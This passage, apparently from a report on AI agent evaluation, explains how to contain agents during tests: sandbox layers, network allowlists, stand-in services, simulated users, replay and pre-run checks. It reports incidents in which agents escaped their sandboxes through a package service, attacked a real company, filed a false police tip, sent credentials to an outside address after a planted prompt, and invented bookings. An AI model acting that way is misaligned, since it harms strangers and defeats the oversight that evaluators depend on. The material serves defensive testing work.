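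An ethics board might still approve a live test without prior consent. The Common Rule allows this when the risk is minimal and the research could not practicably be done otherwise, and it requires researchers to inform people afterwards where appropriate. That seems a reasonable standard for evaluators whom the rule doesn't bind. A single polite enquiry to a museum could meet it, but not two hundred enquiries or a test that might send false evidence to the police.

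Informing people afterwards only works if it happens quickly. Anthropic discovered the false homicide tip on 28 September, more than two months after its agent submitted it. The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Search Engine Journal reported. AISI contacted the people and organisations affected by its own test and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there. In October, the US administration ordered AI companies to notify affected parties and fix incidents involving their models, according to The Insider.

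Laws on unauthorised computer access protect the owners of systems more directly. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires that the person knew the access was unauthorised. An agent is not a person in law, so a court would have to consider what the people running it knew and intended. An evaluator who believed the sandbox was sealed probably lacked the required intent. One who had seen a 21% rate and opened the connection anyway would have a weaker defence, though it is unclear how a court would decide. Victims may also be able to sue for negligence, which doesn't require intent.

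Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who founded the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that prosecutors must investigate once a victim of an AI agent files a criminal complaint, and must bring charges if an offence is plausible. That is truer of countries where prosecution is mandatory than of the United States or England, where prosecutors have discretion. But the political mood was not lenient in October, when the Super Intelligence Force, a new US oversight body, called the actions of Anthropic's agents unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems.

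Professional security testers get written permission from the owner of each system before they touch it. An evaluator's scope doesn't replace that permission, because evaluators can't authorise anything on a computer that belongs to someone else.

### What AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic now allow

After the incidents, all three organisations restricted internet access, though not in the same way.

AISI now requires active justification for granting internet access. It already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations and is adding them to its simulated networks. It still wants realistic tests and hopes the controls will preserve most of the benefits of open access.

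OpenAI sorts experiments by how dangerous they are. It bars high-risk ones from the internet. The ban includes indirect routes through other systems because the agents in July had no direct connection. If a task needs web pages, high-risk experiments can use only a service that supplies stored copies. Other research can use the same service to fetch live pages if OpenAI approves each case.

Anthropic has restricted access the most. In August, it made a sandbox without internet access the default for its own cybersecurity tests and those of outside partners. If a partner needed the internet to test an unreleased model, Anthropic would consider whether the partner could reliably detect and halt a run that left its declared scope. In October, after finding the police tip and the other unwanted actions on real websites, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations. The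 Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the cut-off will last until Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Meanwhile, Anthropic has moved some public evaluations offline and dropped others. By early December, it did not appear to have announced that it would restore live access.

According to The Tribune, Anthropic tried its new detection and blocking tools on the reported cases, and they blocked every one. This is encouraging but weak evidence of a high d. Anthropic presumably knew about these cases when it built the tools, and there can't have been many cases. Even 20 successes out of 20 would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 14%.

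Banning live access in evaluations would not prevent incidents that happen outside them. Search Engine Journal describes a case in which Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the usual fee while an Anthropic researcher was using the model for ordinary work.

A complete ban is easy to enforce and, after a year like 2026, sensible as a temporary measure, but it would be a poor permanent policy. If nobody tests an agent on live websites before release, it will first encounter a redesigned form or a confused volunteer in a customer's browser, with more users and probably less supervision. Case-by-case approval avoids this, but its value depends on who approves the experiments, and a researcher with a deadline shouldn't be the only approver. Anthropic's August condition seems the best of these standards because it ties access to the evaluator's ability to stop a run. It doesn't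 specify how reliable that ability has to be, but the formula could help set that requirement.

### Could closed tests have predicted the incidents?

Before the incidents came to light, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argued that tests could become much more realistic without becoming significantly more dangerous. They suggested giving agents goals very unlikely to lead to serious harm. Evaluators could also use settings where harm is difficult, such as isolated environments and capture-the-flag exercises, and design them so that agents have little to gain from harmful actions. They acknowledged that a maximally realistic test with no precautions could cause the harm it was meant to help prevent.

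The incidents of 2026 show that these suggestions are harder to carry out than they sound, but not that a realistic test has to be dangerous. The agent that broke into the Australian government website had a harmless goal, and Anthropic's four incidents all happened in capture-the-flag exercises. Impossible tasks unintentionally gave agents a strong incentive to look outside the exercise. But in most of these cases, the precaution was missing or broken. A flag is a safe target only if the agent can't reach anything else, and a well-designed test has a solution.

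A more serious objection is that years of closed testing by developers did not predict what happened. AISI had never before seen an agent try to manipulate a real person in this way. If closed tests miss behaviour this important, perhaps only live access can reveal it.

Closed tests had partly revealed the problem. Anthropic says that it had already described both of the failings it blames, biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task, in reports published with earlier models. The missing step was to predict, from the fact that a model is sometimes reckless, that about one run in five would go out of scope if the connection were opened. Anthropic later reproduced the behaviour in a simulation, which shows that a closed test can bring it out.

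That was much easier in hindsight, though, and not every simulation gave such a clear warning. In August, Anthropic tested models in simulated scenarios based partly on the AISI and Hugging Face incidents. One model, which Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that reward cheating, broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies, but several publicly available models did not misbehave to the same degree. Someone who saw only those results might have felt reassured about giving a released model live access.

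The objection is right that a clean closed test doesn't prove live access is safe. But it doesn't make live access a better way to discover dangerous behaviour, because the discoveries in 2026 involved harm to strangers, and in several cases the evaluators didn't notice for weeks or months. An evaluator can instead write down the rate of dangerous behaviour that the closed test predicts, do 25 live runs with a person approving each action, and compare the two. If the agent tries something in the live runs that it never tried in several hundred closed ones, the approver blocks it, and the evaluator learns that the closed test needs more work before anyone relies on it.

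## Making a contained test more realistic

When a closed test fails to predict what an agent does on a live site, the test setting may have something wrong or be missing something, such as a realistic error message or a colleague who takes a day to reply. Evaluators can add many of these features without letting the agent reach anyone outside the test.

An agent that does office work might have to order six desk chairs from a supplier's web shop, ask a colleague which day someone can receive them, and enter the delivery in the shared calendar. A live run would spend real money and interrupt a real colleague. To contain the task, the evaluator needs substitutes for the shop, the payment service, the calendar and the colleague, and each can fail in a different way.

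### Working copies of websites and office software

A contained test can run the real version of some office software. GitLab, which programmers use to store and review code, can run on a company's own computers, so an evaluator can install it in a container and fill it with invented projects. The code behind a supplier's online shop is usually private, so the evaluator has to build a lookalike. WebArena's shop, for example, runs on open-source shop software, so its agents use a real checkout, but not that of any particular company.

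*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) used local copies of GitLab, the file-sharing program OwnCloud and the task tracker Plane, and let agents chat with simulated colleagues. The researchers wrote 80 tasks by hand, used GPT-4o to generate variations, and checked all 356 resulting tasks themselves. In one task, a fired employee asks the agent to make a private code repository public, and several models did it.

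The seven models acted unsafely in 49% (Claude Sonnet 4) to 73% (o3-mini) of the tasks in which they reached the risky step. Li and colleagues' higher range, 50–86%, covers only tasks with harmless requests.

In 35–49% of tasks, the agent never reached the risky step, usually because it got lost on a website, couldn't log in or used a tool incorrectly. If the researchers had counted those runs as safe, Sonnet 4's rate of unsafe behavior would have fallen from 49% to about 30%. A copied website with a faulty login page can therefore make an agent look safer than it is. The fault shows up as a cluster of runs that end at the same page.

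The grading also needs checking. People who reviewed 100 of GPT-4o's runs judged 72% of them unsafe, while the grading model had flagged only 36%. It often missed cases where the agent carried out an unsafe request without explicitly agreeing to it. The published rates of unsafe behavior are therefore probably too low, at least for GPT-4o.

Copies also go out of date. If the supplier adds a step to its checkout, the copy won't have it until someone clicks through both versions, notices the change and adds it.

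### Saved pages in place of live search

If the agent has to find a supplier first, the evaluator can save a large set of web pages and give the agent a tool for searching them, in place of a live search engine. BrowseComp-Plus works this way. The agent still has to choose search terms, read long pages and decide which sources to trust.

The collection contains only the pages its builders thought to save, so an agent that takes an unexpected route will reach dead links. If the builders start from pages that hold the answers, they also have to add many plausible pages that don't, or searching will be much easier than on the real web.

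Evaluators can find missing pages by checking the logs. If 60 of the 200 pages an agent requests are missing, a wrong answer from that run is weak evidence of what the agent can do. Evaluators therefore have to record what each search returned, as Zhu and colleagues advise.

A contained test can also look unrealistic to the agent if the dates don't match, for example if its computer shows December but no page is newer than March. Setting the container's clock to the day the pages were collected fixes this.

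### Stand-in services and imitated tools

An evaluator can't run a real payment service in a container, because the bank won't provide a copy. The evaluator can instead use a stand-in, a small program that accepts the agent's request, returns a plausible answer and records what the agent sent. If the agent buys chairs, for example, the stand-in returns "approved" and stores the amount, card number and recipient. The evaluator can then see what the agent tried to do without any money moving.

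In *OpenSkillRisk*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do with risky "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that users download to extend an agent. They collected 175,891 skills from two public marketplaces and narrowed them down to 263. Of these, 139 were malicious and 124 were dangerous only in some circumstances. Each skill came with a harmless task and a sandbox in which stand-ins replaced every outside service.

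Across 13 models and three harnesses, agents carried out the unsafe action in 17% to 53% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code had the lowest rate, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI had the highest. Some agents recognised the risk and went ahead anyway, or warned the user only after the damage was done.

Before using each task, the researchers tried it on an agent to check that the task ran to the end, that the agent faced the risky decision, and that it could finish the job safely. Other evaluators should copy that last check, because agents in the 2026 incidents often went out of scope when they had no permitted solution.

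A stand-in for a real service that returns fixed answers works only until the agent checks the result of an earlier action. If the agent pays for some chairs and then requests a receipt, a simple stand-in has no record of the payment. The log will then contain contradictory responses, or the agent will repeat the same request because nothing seems to have changed.

A language model can simulate the tools an agent uses and give more varied responses than a fixed script would. ToolEmu introduced this approach, although human reviewers judged nearly a third of the failures it found to be invalid.

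*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026; a different Liu) tested how accurately models imitate tools. It gave seven models 400 tool calls from 167 simulated environments. For each call, the model received the stored data and the tool's code, and had to produce the tool's reply and the correct changes to the data. When the call changed nothing, the models got the data right at least 99% of the time. When it changed something, they got the data right 10–23% of the time. The rate was 36–72% for calls that made a single change, but no model exceeded 4% for calls that made five.

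The error often didn't show in the reply. Among calls that should have changed at least three values, four of the models still produced exactly the right reply in 50–64% of the cases where they got the data wrong. In the office task, the agent would read "Order placed" even though the stock, budget and delivery slots had not changed. It would discover the problem only if it opened the order history.

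These figures probably overstate how often an imitated tool would mislead an agent. The scoring required an exact match, even for values that no model could predict, such as the time on a clock, and the models ran without extended reasoning. Still, the results suggest that an ordinary program should keep the data and a language model should write only the text.

Tool imitation has improved since ToolEmu. The simulator in *ParaAgent* (2026) first applies fixed rules to check that the tool exists and that the agent has filled in the required fields. These rules would catch a required field left empty on the museum's form, which a model acting alone might accept. The simulator then reuses a recorded response where it can. Otherwise, a model trained on 241,949 real requests and responses writes one.

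*MCP-Persona* (2026) uses code to imitate personal and office applications. Its researchers tested the imitations against 50 records of real use of 14 tools from Lark, an office suite. Half of the records were of failed actions. They put each imitation in the same starting state as the real tool and compared the responses. On two measures of text similarity, the coded imitations scored about three times as high as a simpler imitation, which gave generic error messages where Lark gives specific codes. The difference matters because an agent uses the error message to decide what to try next.

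*The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a test built on 604 real tools, makes the broader objection that imitations omit many of the difficulties of running real tools in unpredictable environments. Better error messages only partly answer this, because people can imitate only the errors they have seen.

### Simulated users and colleagues

When a contained test asks an agent to order chairs, the colleague who knows when someone can receive them is harder to simulate than the shop. Evaluators usually have a language model play the colleague, giving it a role, a few facts and an instruction to answer briefly.

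In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues describe a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. The test used 12 routine tasks, such as welcoming new employees, handling refunds and booking a flight, to see whether agents would leak sensitive data when nobody was attacking them. The institutes agreed on the tasks, but each built its own test environment. They ran three models ten times on each task in both environments, 720 runs in total.

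Most tools ran on local servers, so the institutes could adjust timestamps to fit the story. They also disguised local web addresses and left irrelevant files in place for the agent to sort through. Slack was too hard to reproduce, so the test used a real workspace, which wasn't contained because actual users could see what the agent posted.

One problem was that the simulated user began to act as the assistant in about 5% of Singapore's runs. In one of these, after the agent reported that it had scheduled a meeting, the user offered to schedule it and asked where the notes were. Most of these conversations returned to normal within a few turns, apparently without affecting the scores.

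The simulated user's invented facts did more damage. When an agent said it couldn't find a flight confirmation, the simulated user made up a confirmation number, two flights and a price, and the agent continued as if they were real. Giving the simulated user more facts about the scenario and telling it to stick to them made it invent fewer.

Agents openly recognised the simulation only in the flight-booking task, apparently because of faults in the website. After the site rejected a card, one agent decided it was a demonstration site and looked for a test payment button. Another couldn't open the booking page, so it invented a reservation and added the flights to the calendar. These runs provide little evidence of how the agents would have treated a real booking.

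Scores also differed between the two environments. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, one model was fully correct and fully safe in 58% of runs in Singapore's environment but only 35% in South Korea's. With 60 runs in each, chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap. An evaluator with only one environment could not have known how much the score depended on the environment.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated customers with real ones. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulated customers were too helpful. They supplied names and order numbers at once and rarely complained. Short messages made up 29% of what people wrote, but only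 1% of what GPT-4o wrote.

More careful instructions don't easily make simulated users realistic. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's prompt to reflect what they had learned about people. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a test can be more misleading for some groups than for others.

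Zhou and colleagues recommend that evaluators compare agents on a broad set of tasks with simulated users, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and report whether the conclusions hold. For the office task, the human part could be as simple as a few colleagues volunteering to play themselves for an afternoon.

### Replay and shadow operation

A developer can test a model on requests from real users instead of invented ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, which gave a forecast of how common each would be after release.

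Replayed conversations are very hard to recognise as tests. When a model sorted records into tests and real use, it labelled 5.1% of the replays as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of runs from conventional evaluations.

Among kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, replay predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for a standard set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, replay's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Many rates barely changed, which made that assumption hard to improve on.

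Replay's largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the replay software and the software that runs ChatGPT. Without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

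A developer can check for this fault before releasing anything by having the current model replay its own past conversations. If the model misbehaves at a different rate than it did the first time, the replay software is the likely cause.

Agents are harder to replay because a new model may run a command that the old one never ran, so the record has no response to it. Williams and colleagues used a model to simulate the missing responses and tested it on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex. Another model, shown pairs of one real and one simulated ending, at first mistook the simulated ending for the real one in only 11.6% of pairs. The rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulating model had the original record, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

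This is an impressive result, but GPT-5.4 did both the imitating and the judging. A stronger judge, or an engineer who knows the code, might still tell the difference.

OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get private conversations. They can instead use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. But WildChat contains chats, so it offers little help with agents that use tools.

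In shadow operation, the agent receives real inputs as they arrive, but the harness logs its actions instead of carrying them out. For a month, the agent could receive copies of the office manager's emails and the supplier's current prices and propose orders that nobody sends, while the manager does the job as usual. The evaluator could then compare each proposal with what the manager did and ask about the differences, since the agent's proposal may sometimes have been better.

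Shadow operation includes the current week's odd requests and price changes, so the test's builder doesn't have to invent them. However, people respond to what the manager does, not to what the agent proposes. If the agent proposes a cheaper chair, the supplier's next email will still be about the one the manager bought. The agent may then try to cancel an order it never placed or ask why the wrong chair is coming. After each decision, the evaluator should therefore tell the agent what the manager actually did, and should score each decision separately.

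Even reading can have effects, such as marking an email as read, so the agent should work from copies. The people who wrote those emails should also know that an agent is reading them.

### Turning the chair order into a contained test

The evaluator can combine these methods. The shop becomes a lookalike built on open-source software, and the email and calendar programs run locally. A stand-in takes the payment, and a language model plays the colleague. One ordinary database holds the facts they all share, because if the colleague's free days existed only in the model's instructions, the calendar would eventually contradict them.

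| Detail | What has to agree | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | The clock, emails, delivery slots, calendar and public holidays | The shop offers a delivery date that has passed |
| Names | The colleague's name and address in every program | The directory and the calendar spell the name differently |
| Delays | Replies come after minutes or hours, and some come the next day | The colleague answers every email within two seconds |
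| Error messages | The supplier's wording for a rejected card, an expired session or a sold-out chair | Every problem produces the same message |
| Stored data | Stock, budget and order history all change after a purchase | A confirmed order is missing from the history |
| Clutter | Old orders, unrelated emails and an unfinished draft | The inbox holds only what the task needs |

When the agent has nothing left to do, the harness can move the clock to the next morning, so nobody has to wait overnight for the delayed replies.

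The office buys supplies anyway, so a person can record ordinary visits to the real shop without burdening the supplier. Half of the recordings should include an error, such as a mistyped postcode or an expired session. The same person then repeats the steps on the copy of the shop, from the same starting point, and compares the pages and messages with the recordings.

After fixing the obvious differences, the evaluator can prepare 100 pairs of records, each with one visit to the real shop and one to the copy. A person should do the same task in both visits, so that no agent touches the live site. People who know the shop, and separately a language model, then try to pick the real one in each pair. Guessing would give between 40 and 60 correct answers about 95% of the time, so a judge who gets 58 right may be guessing, but one who gets 75 right can tell the real shop from the copy. A score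 of 25 is also a bad sign, because the judge can tell the two apart but mistakes the copy for the real shop, perhaps because it is tidier.

Judges should give their reasons so that the evaluator knows what to repair. The next round needs new records and preferably new judges, or the evaluator may only learn how to satisfy the old ones. Passing this check is evidence only about the pages in the records. If the agent later opens a page that nobody compared, such as the cancellation page, the evaluator should check it before trusting the run.

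### What a contained test leaves out

A simulated colleague can be slow, forgetful or rude if its instructions call for it, but a real one might also do things nobody thought to specify, such as reading "six chairs" as "sixteen" or not answering after the third message. When Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public project, it failed partly because the maintainer refused the code. Anyone simulating that incident has to decide how suspicious to make the maintainer, and that choice largely determines whether the attack succeeds.

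The real supplier may also have a fraud check, unknown to the builders, that holds any order for more than five chairs until someone phones the office. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use. Replay helps with situations that have already occurred, but it can easily miss rare ones. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it.

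A reset also erases consequences that would last outside the test. If an agent orders the wrong chairs in a real office, the money is missing from next month's budget and a colleague has to arrange the return. A longer simulation can carry the budget over from one order to the next, but its author would still have to guess whether the supplier would stop giving the company credit after the third cancelled order.

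## Limiting live access and checking the limits before a run

Some questions, such as whether a real volunteer understands an enquiry, can be answered only with a connection to the real world, but a partial connection is enough. A partial interface passes some real inputs or actions and blocks, delays or imitates the rest. In the museum task, the agent could read the museum's real website and fill in its real contact form. The harness would hold the form until a person approved it, and any email would go to a simulated mailbox.

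Building such an interface takes several layers of control, and most of them make the test a little less like ordinary use.

### A virtual machine with a network control outside it

The agent's browser and any code the agent runs need a barrier around them. An ordinary container shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine it runs on, so an agent that took over the kernel would control everything else on that machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel. METR's *Isolation Levels*, a guide to METR's testing platform, describes several barriers that keep agents off the shared kernel and recommends them for every test compatible with them.

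Some tests can't run behind the barrier, and others run slowly. In one of METR's virtual machines, a browser with its usual protections fails. In another, a loop could start about 410 programs a second, but only about 35 under a setting that records each program before it starts. If the agent has an hour to finish, a slow machine can look like a lack of ability. The evaluator can check for this by running a known solution with and without the barrier, then adjust the time limit.

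Isolation can also make an agent harder to monitor. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that business customers' security software couldn't inspect activity inside it. Before the first run, an evaluator therefore has to set up a way to export logs from the machine.

A separate network control should limit outgoing connections from outside the virtual machine, where an agent can't change it even with full control inside. On 9 July 2026, one of OpenAI's agents had full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, and OpenAI reports that the network control still blocked its attempt to reach the internet. The agent later got out through the package service.

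### What a permitted destination adds

The safest starting point is a closed network. Anthropic's August 2026 requirements for outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models allow only one connection out of the sandbox by default, to the model.

For the museum task, the evaluator would add the museum's website to the list of permitted sites, and perhaps the ticketing company that hosts its form. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes a list that matches exact names, so permitting example.com doesn't permit shop.example.com. This can make the test less realistic, because web pages often load a map or a date picker from another company, and a form may not work without it. On METR's platform, a missing address shows up during the run as a failed connection rather than a platform error, so someone reading the results could easily blame the agent. METR's usual filter for named sites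 also doesn't work with an ordinary browser on encrypted pages, so a browser test needs a different set-up.

A short list of permitted services can still give an agent broad access, because the agent can use whatever each service can reach or do on its behalf. OpenAI's package service fetched software from the internet, so an agent that misused it could reach the internet too. A stored set of packages with no outside connection would have worked for many of the same tasks without giving the agent that access.

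A permitted service can be misused even if it gives no access to other services. An outsider reported to Anthropic that instructions hidden in a file could make Claude Cowork upload a user's files to a stranger's Anthropic account. The network control allowed the upload because Cowork has to contact Anthropic to work. Anthropic now treats permitting an address as permitting every function available there, and it restricted the connection to requests from the user's own session. An evaluator should therefore write down what an agent could upload, publish, buy or send at each permitted address.

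Some connections don't appear on the list, such as web search that a model's provider may run on its own computers, where the sandbox's rules have no effect. METR advises evaluators to treat turning on such a tool as granting network access.

### Why the layers must fail independently

Suppose two layers each fail in one experiment out of 100. If the failures are independent, both will fail together in one experiment out of 10,000. But suppose that in one experiment out of 200, a single mistake disables both, such as a wrong entry in a settings file that both of them read. The chance that both fail is then

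0.005 + 0.995 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0051

or about 51 times as high. Making either layer ten times as reliable would barely change the result, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared mistake.

The numbers are only an illustration, and they probably understate the risk, because an agent that looks for a way out will find weak points more often than chance would. But the calculation shows why a second copy of the same control adds so little. OpenAI now uses one network control at the sandbox and another in the surrounding group of machines, and it is adding controls to stop a compromised service from opening new routes out. Its earlier layers were also separate, but the package service offered a way past them. Anthropic admitted that before its incidents it had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the test environment.

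Evaluators should also be wary of parts they build themselves. In Anthropic's products, the widely used isolation software held up, but the company's own network filter failed.

### Credentials, read-only access and caps

In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving a harmful prompt to Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In 24 of 25 repetitions, the agent read the login details for a cloud service and sent them to an outside address. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have prevented this, because the instructions came from the user and looked like ordinary work.

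An agent can't give away a password that it never has. On METR's platform, a program outside the sandbox can add the login details to each permitted request after it leaves. The agent can still use the account for anything that the rules allow, so the account should have very few permissions. Each run should also have its own account, since OpenAI's agents used their shared login to leave each other messages. With this design, the evaluator loses any evidence of how the agent handles credentials. In the App Store experiment, for example, the agent asked for help with credentials that it already had, and this design would have hidden that mistake.

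Read-only access lets the agent fetch pages but not submit anything. METR permits only three kinds of request to most named sites, all meant for reading, and lets agents download code from GitHub but not upload it. METR warns that the permitted requests can still convey information or trigger actions. Read-only access can also block harmless requests. Many websites handle a search box the same way as a contact form, so the agent might be unable to search the museum's calendar unless the evaluator makes an exception for that page.

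Caps limit the damage from repetition. The program that counts submissions has to run outside the agent's control and cover the whole experiment, not each agent separately. For spending, a prepaid card with £30 on it is a better limit than an instruction to spend no more than £30. A cap on model costs doesn't limit what an agent buys. The "Connect" part of AISI's 2026 engineering playbook helps an organisation control what it pays model providers, but an agent could stay well within that budget and still buy thirty museum tickets.

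Caps also slow the experiment and make it less realistic. At two submissions a day, 25 runs take 13 days, and the museum may change its website in the meantime. An agent that is allowed to submit only once can't show how it would recover from a rejected form.

### Approval for actions that nobody can undo

Nobody can take the form back once it reaches the museum, so the harness should hold it until a person approves it. The reviewer needs to see the exact text and recipient, because a summary by the agent might leave out the invented phone number.

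Anthropic says that the more permission requests Claude Code users saw, the less attention they paid to each one. Users approved about 93% of the requests, but that doesn't prove they were careless, since most of the requests may have been harmless. An evaluator can measure a reviewer's attention directly by slipping in a few drafts with a known fault, such as the wrong museum, and counting how many the reviewer catches. The harness must discard these drafts even if the reviewer approves them.

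Asking for approval less often also helps. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox where it could do routine work without asking, requests fell by 84%. The museum experiment needs only one approval per run, for the submission. But if the reviewer takes twenty minutes, the form's session may expire, and the agent then has to deal with an error that the experiment caused, so someone has to be ready to review drafts whenever agents are running.

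### AISI's sandboxing toolkit

Evaluators can use existing tools for some of this. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes three free additions to Inspect, the institute's software for testing AI models. One runs containers on a single computer and is the easiest to start with. Another uses Kubernetes, a system for managing many containers, to build larger environments. The third uses Proxmox, which manages virtual machines, for high-risk tests. METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, have adopted parts of the toolkit.

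Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends the agent's commands into it. AISI's *Sandboxing*, a page of the software's manual, explains that a tool call starts in Inspect's main process, and that work such as running a command often needs to happen in the sandbox. Someone writing a new tool can easily leave that work in the main process by mistake. A tool that fetches web pages from there uses the evaluator's own connection, and the sandbox's limits don't apply to it.

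To match isolation to an evaluation, AISI considers three questions separately. Tooling isolation restricts which tools the agent has and whether it can run code. Host isolation protects the computer underneath, and network isolation controls what the agent can contact. The answers for three experiments might look like this:

| Experiment | Tools | Host | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering chairs from a copied shop | Browser, email and calendar | Container | Closed |
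| Sending an enquiry to the museum | Browser only | Virtual machine | The museum's site and the host of its form |
| Testing an unreleased model's hacking skills | Command line and any code | Virtual machine on separate hardware | Closed, with the necessary software stored inside |

Strong isolation of one kind doesn't make up for weak isolation of another. In July 2026, AISI's virtual machines kept its agents away from the institute's other systems, and AISI found that none of the agents had tried to break out. But the agents still reached strangers through the internet connection AISI had given them.

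AISI had released the toolkit almost a year before that, in August 2025. The method sets out the choices but leaves each decision to the technical lead and a senior person responsible for the test. It can't help much if they keep approving the same settings while the models improve.

### Checking the limits before the first run

In Anthropic's four incidents, the prompts described a closed network, but the network was open. Anthropic now requires its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

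A basic connection test takes a few minutes. Someone tries to connect from inside the sandbox to a permitted address, which should succeed, and to a server that the evaluator owns but hasn't permitted, which should fail. Both attempts are necessary because a broken test program would reach neither address, and the second attempt alone would then make an open network look closed. The evaluator should also read the final settings, which can reveal a permitted address that nobody thought to test. METR recommends reading them because its platform doesn't yet test the sandbox automatically before a run. The connection test is still useful because it can reveal a rule that the software doesn't enforce.

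For cybersecurity tests, Anthropic also wants the model to look for weaknesses in its own sandbox. The model first examines the configuration, then tries to get out, and is told to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise this closely with the internet disconnected, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first.

Anthropic recommends checking the limits at length before a run. A short check can miss a weakness that agents are likely to find in a larger test. If agents find a certain weakness in one attempt out of 500, then 50 trial attempts have only about a 10% chance of revealing it, but the chance that at least one agent finds it in a test with 1,000 runs is about 86%.

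The evaluator also has to confirm that the agent can finish the task within its limits. The most direct way is for a person to do the task through the same network control, stopping just before pressing Submit. If the museum's form needs an address that isn't on the list, the limits make the task impossible.

A task can also become impossible during a run. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the target machine shut down after 24 hours, as configured, while the agent was still working. In another, the agent accidentally cut off its own target by giving two machines the same network address. So the target has to stay up longer than the longest run, and the harness should end the run if the target becomes unreachable.

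Researchers should search for any invented names before every batch of runs. The real company that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked had almost the same name as the fictional target, so the search should include similar spellings. It should also cover people, websites, email addresses and software packages. Some web addresses, such as those ending in ".test", are reserved so that nobody can own them, but an agent may recognise them as fake. Registering an ordinary address for the experiment costs a few pounds, prevents anyone else from owning it and avoids an ending that looks fake.

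Finally, someone should test the stop control during a trial run. METR's platform has one command that ends a run in an orderly way and another that removes it immediately. The tester should time both commands and check that a form waiting for approval isn't submitted afterwards.

### Stating the scope as an instruction

Anthropic wants every prompt to state which targets, actions and connections are in and out of scope. It also wants limits phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access").

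A false claim makes real systems look like part of the fiction, and it gives an agent that finds an open connection no instruction to leave it alone. An instruction not to use such connections applies whether or not the network control works.

For the museum task, the prompt could read: "Use only the museum's website and its booking page. Do not contact anyone in any other way, create an account or pay for anything. Submit the form once. If you cannot finish within these limits, stop and explain why. Stopping will not count against you."

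This wording would spoil a propensity test of whether the agent works out such limits for itself. That kind of test belongs in a closed sandbox, where a wrong guess by the agent harms nobody.

The clearest evidence that prohibitions matter comes from the run in which Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. Anthropic restarted the model from parts of that run, changed its input, and measured how often it then engaged with the company's website.

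| Change to the record | Only read pages or data | Tried to change data, get past a login or scan the site | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A registration record showing that the business was years old | 50% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A notice in the site's own output forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| A prohibition from the operator, in the user's part of the conversation | 0% | 0% | 0% |

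Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so more evidence made almost no difference. The notice stopped most of the engagement, including nearly all of the aggressive kind, and the operator's prohibition stopped all of it.

The percentages are consistent with 48 replays per condition. If there were 48, a true engagement rate of up to about 6% could still have produced zero engagements. The operator's message was also more forceful than the notice and came from a different source, so the experiment can't show which of these made the difference. It also didn't compare an instruction with a claim about the environment. It supports Anthropic's advice on wording indirectly, by showing that this model responded to a lack of permission.

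An instruction can also lose its effect as the agent takes more turns. Anthropic replayed runs in which Mythos 5 had taken harmful actions, adding a reminder of its scope near those points. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Opus 4.7 found the real company after more than 1,800 actions, by which time an instruction in the opening prompt would have been very far back. The Mythos 5 replays began with the harmful behaviour already under way, so an instruction at the start of a run might do more to prevent it. Even so, repeating the scope takes very little effort, and the harness can do it before each risky action and whenever it replaces earlier steps with a summary.

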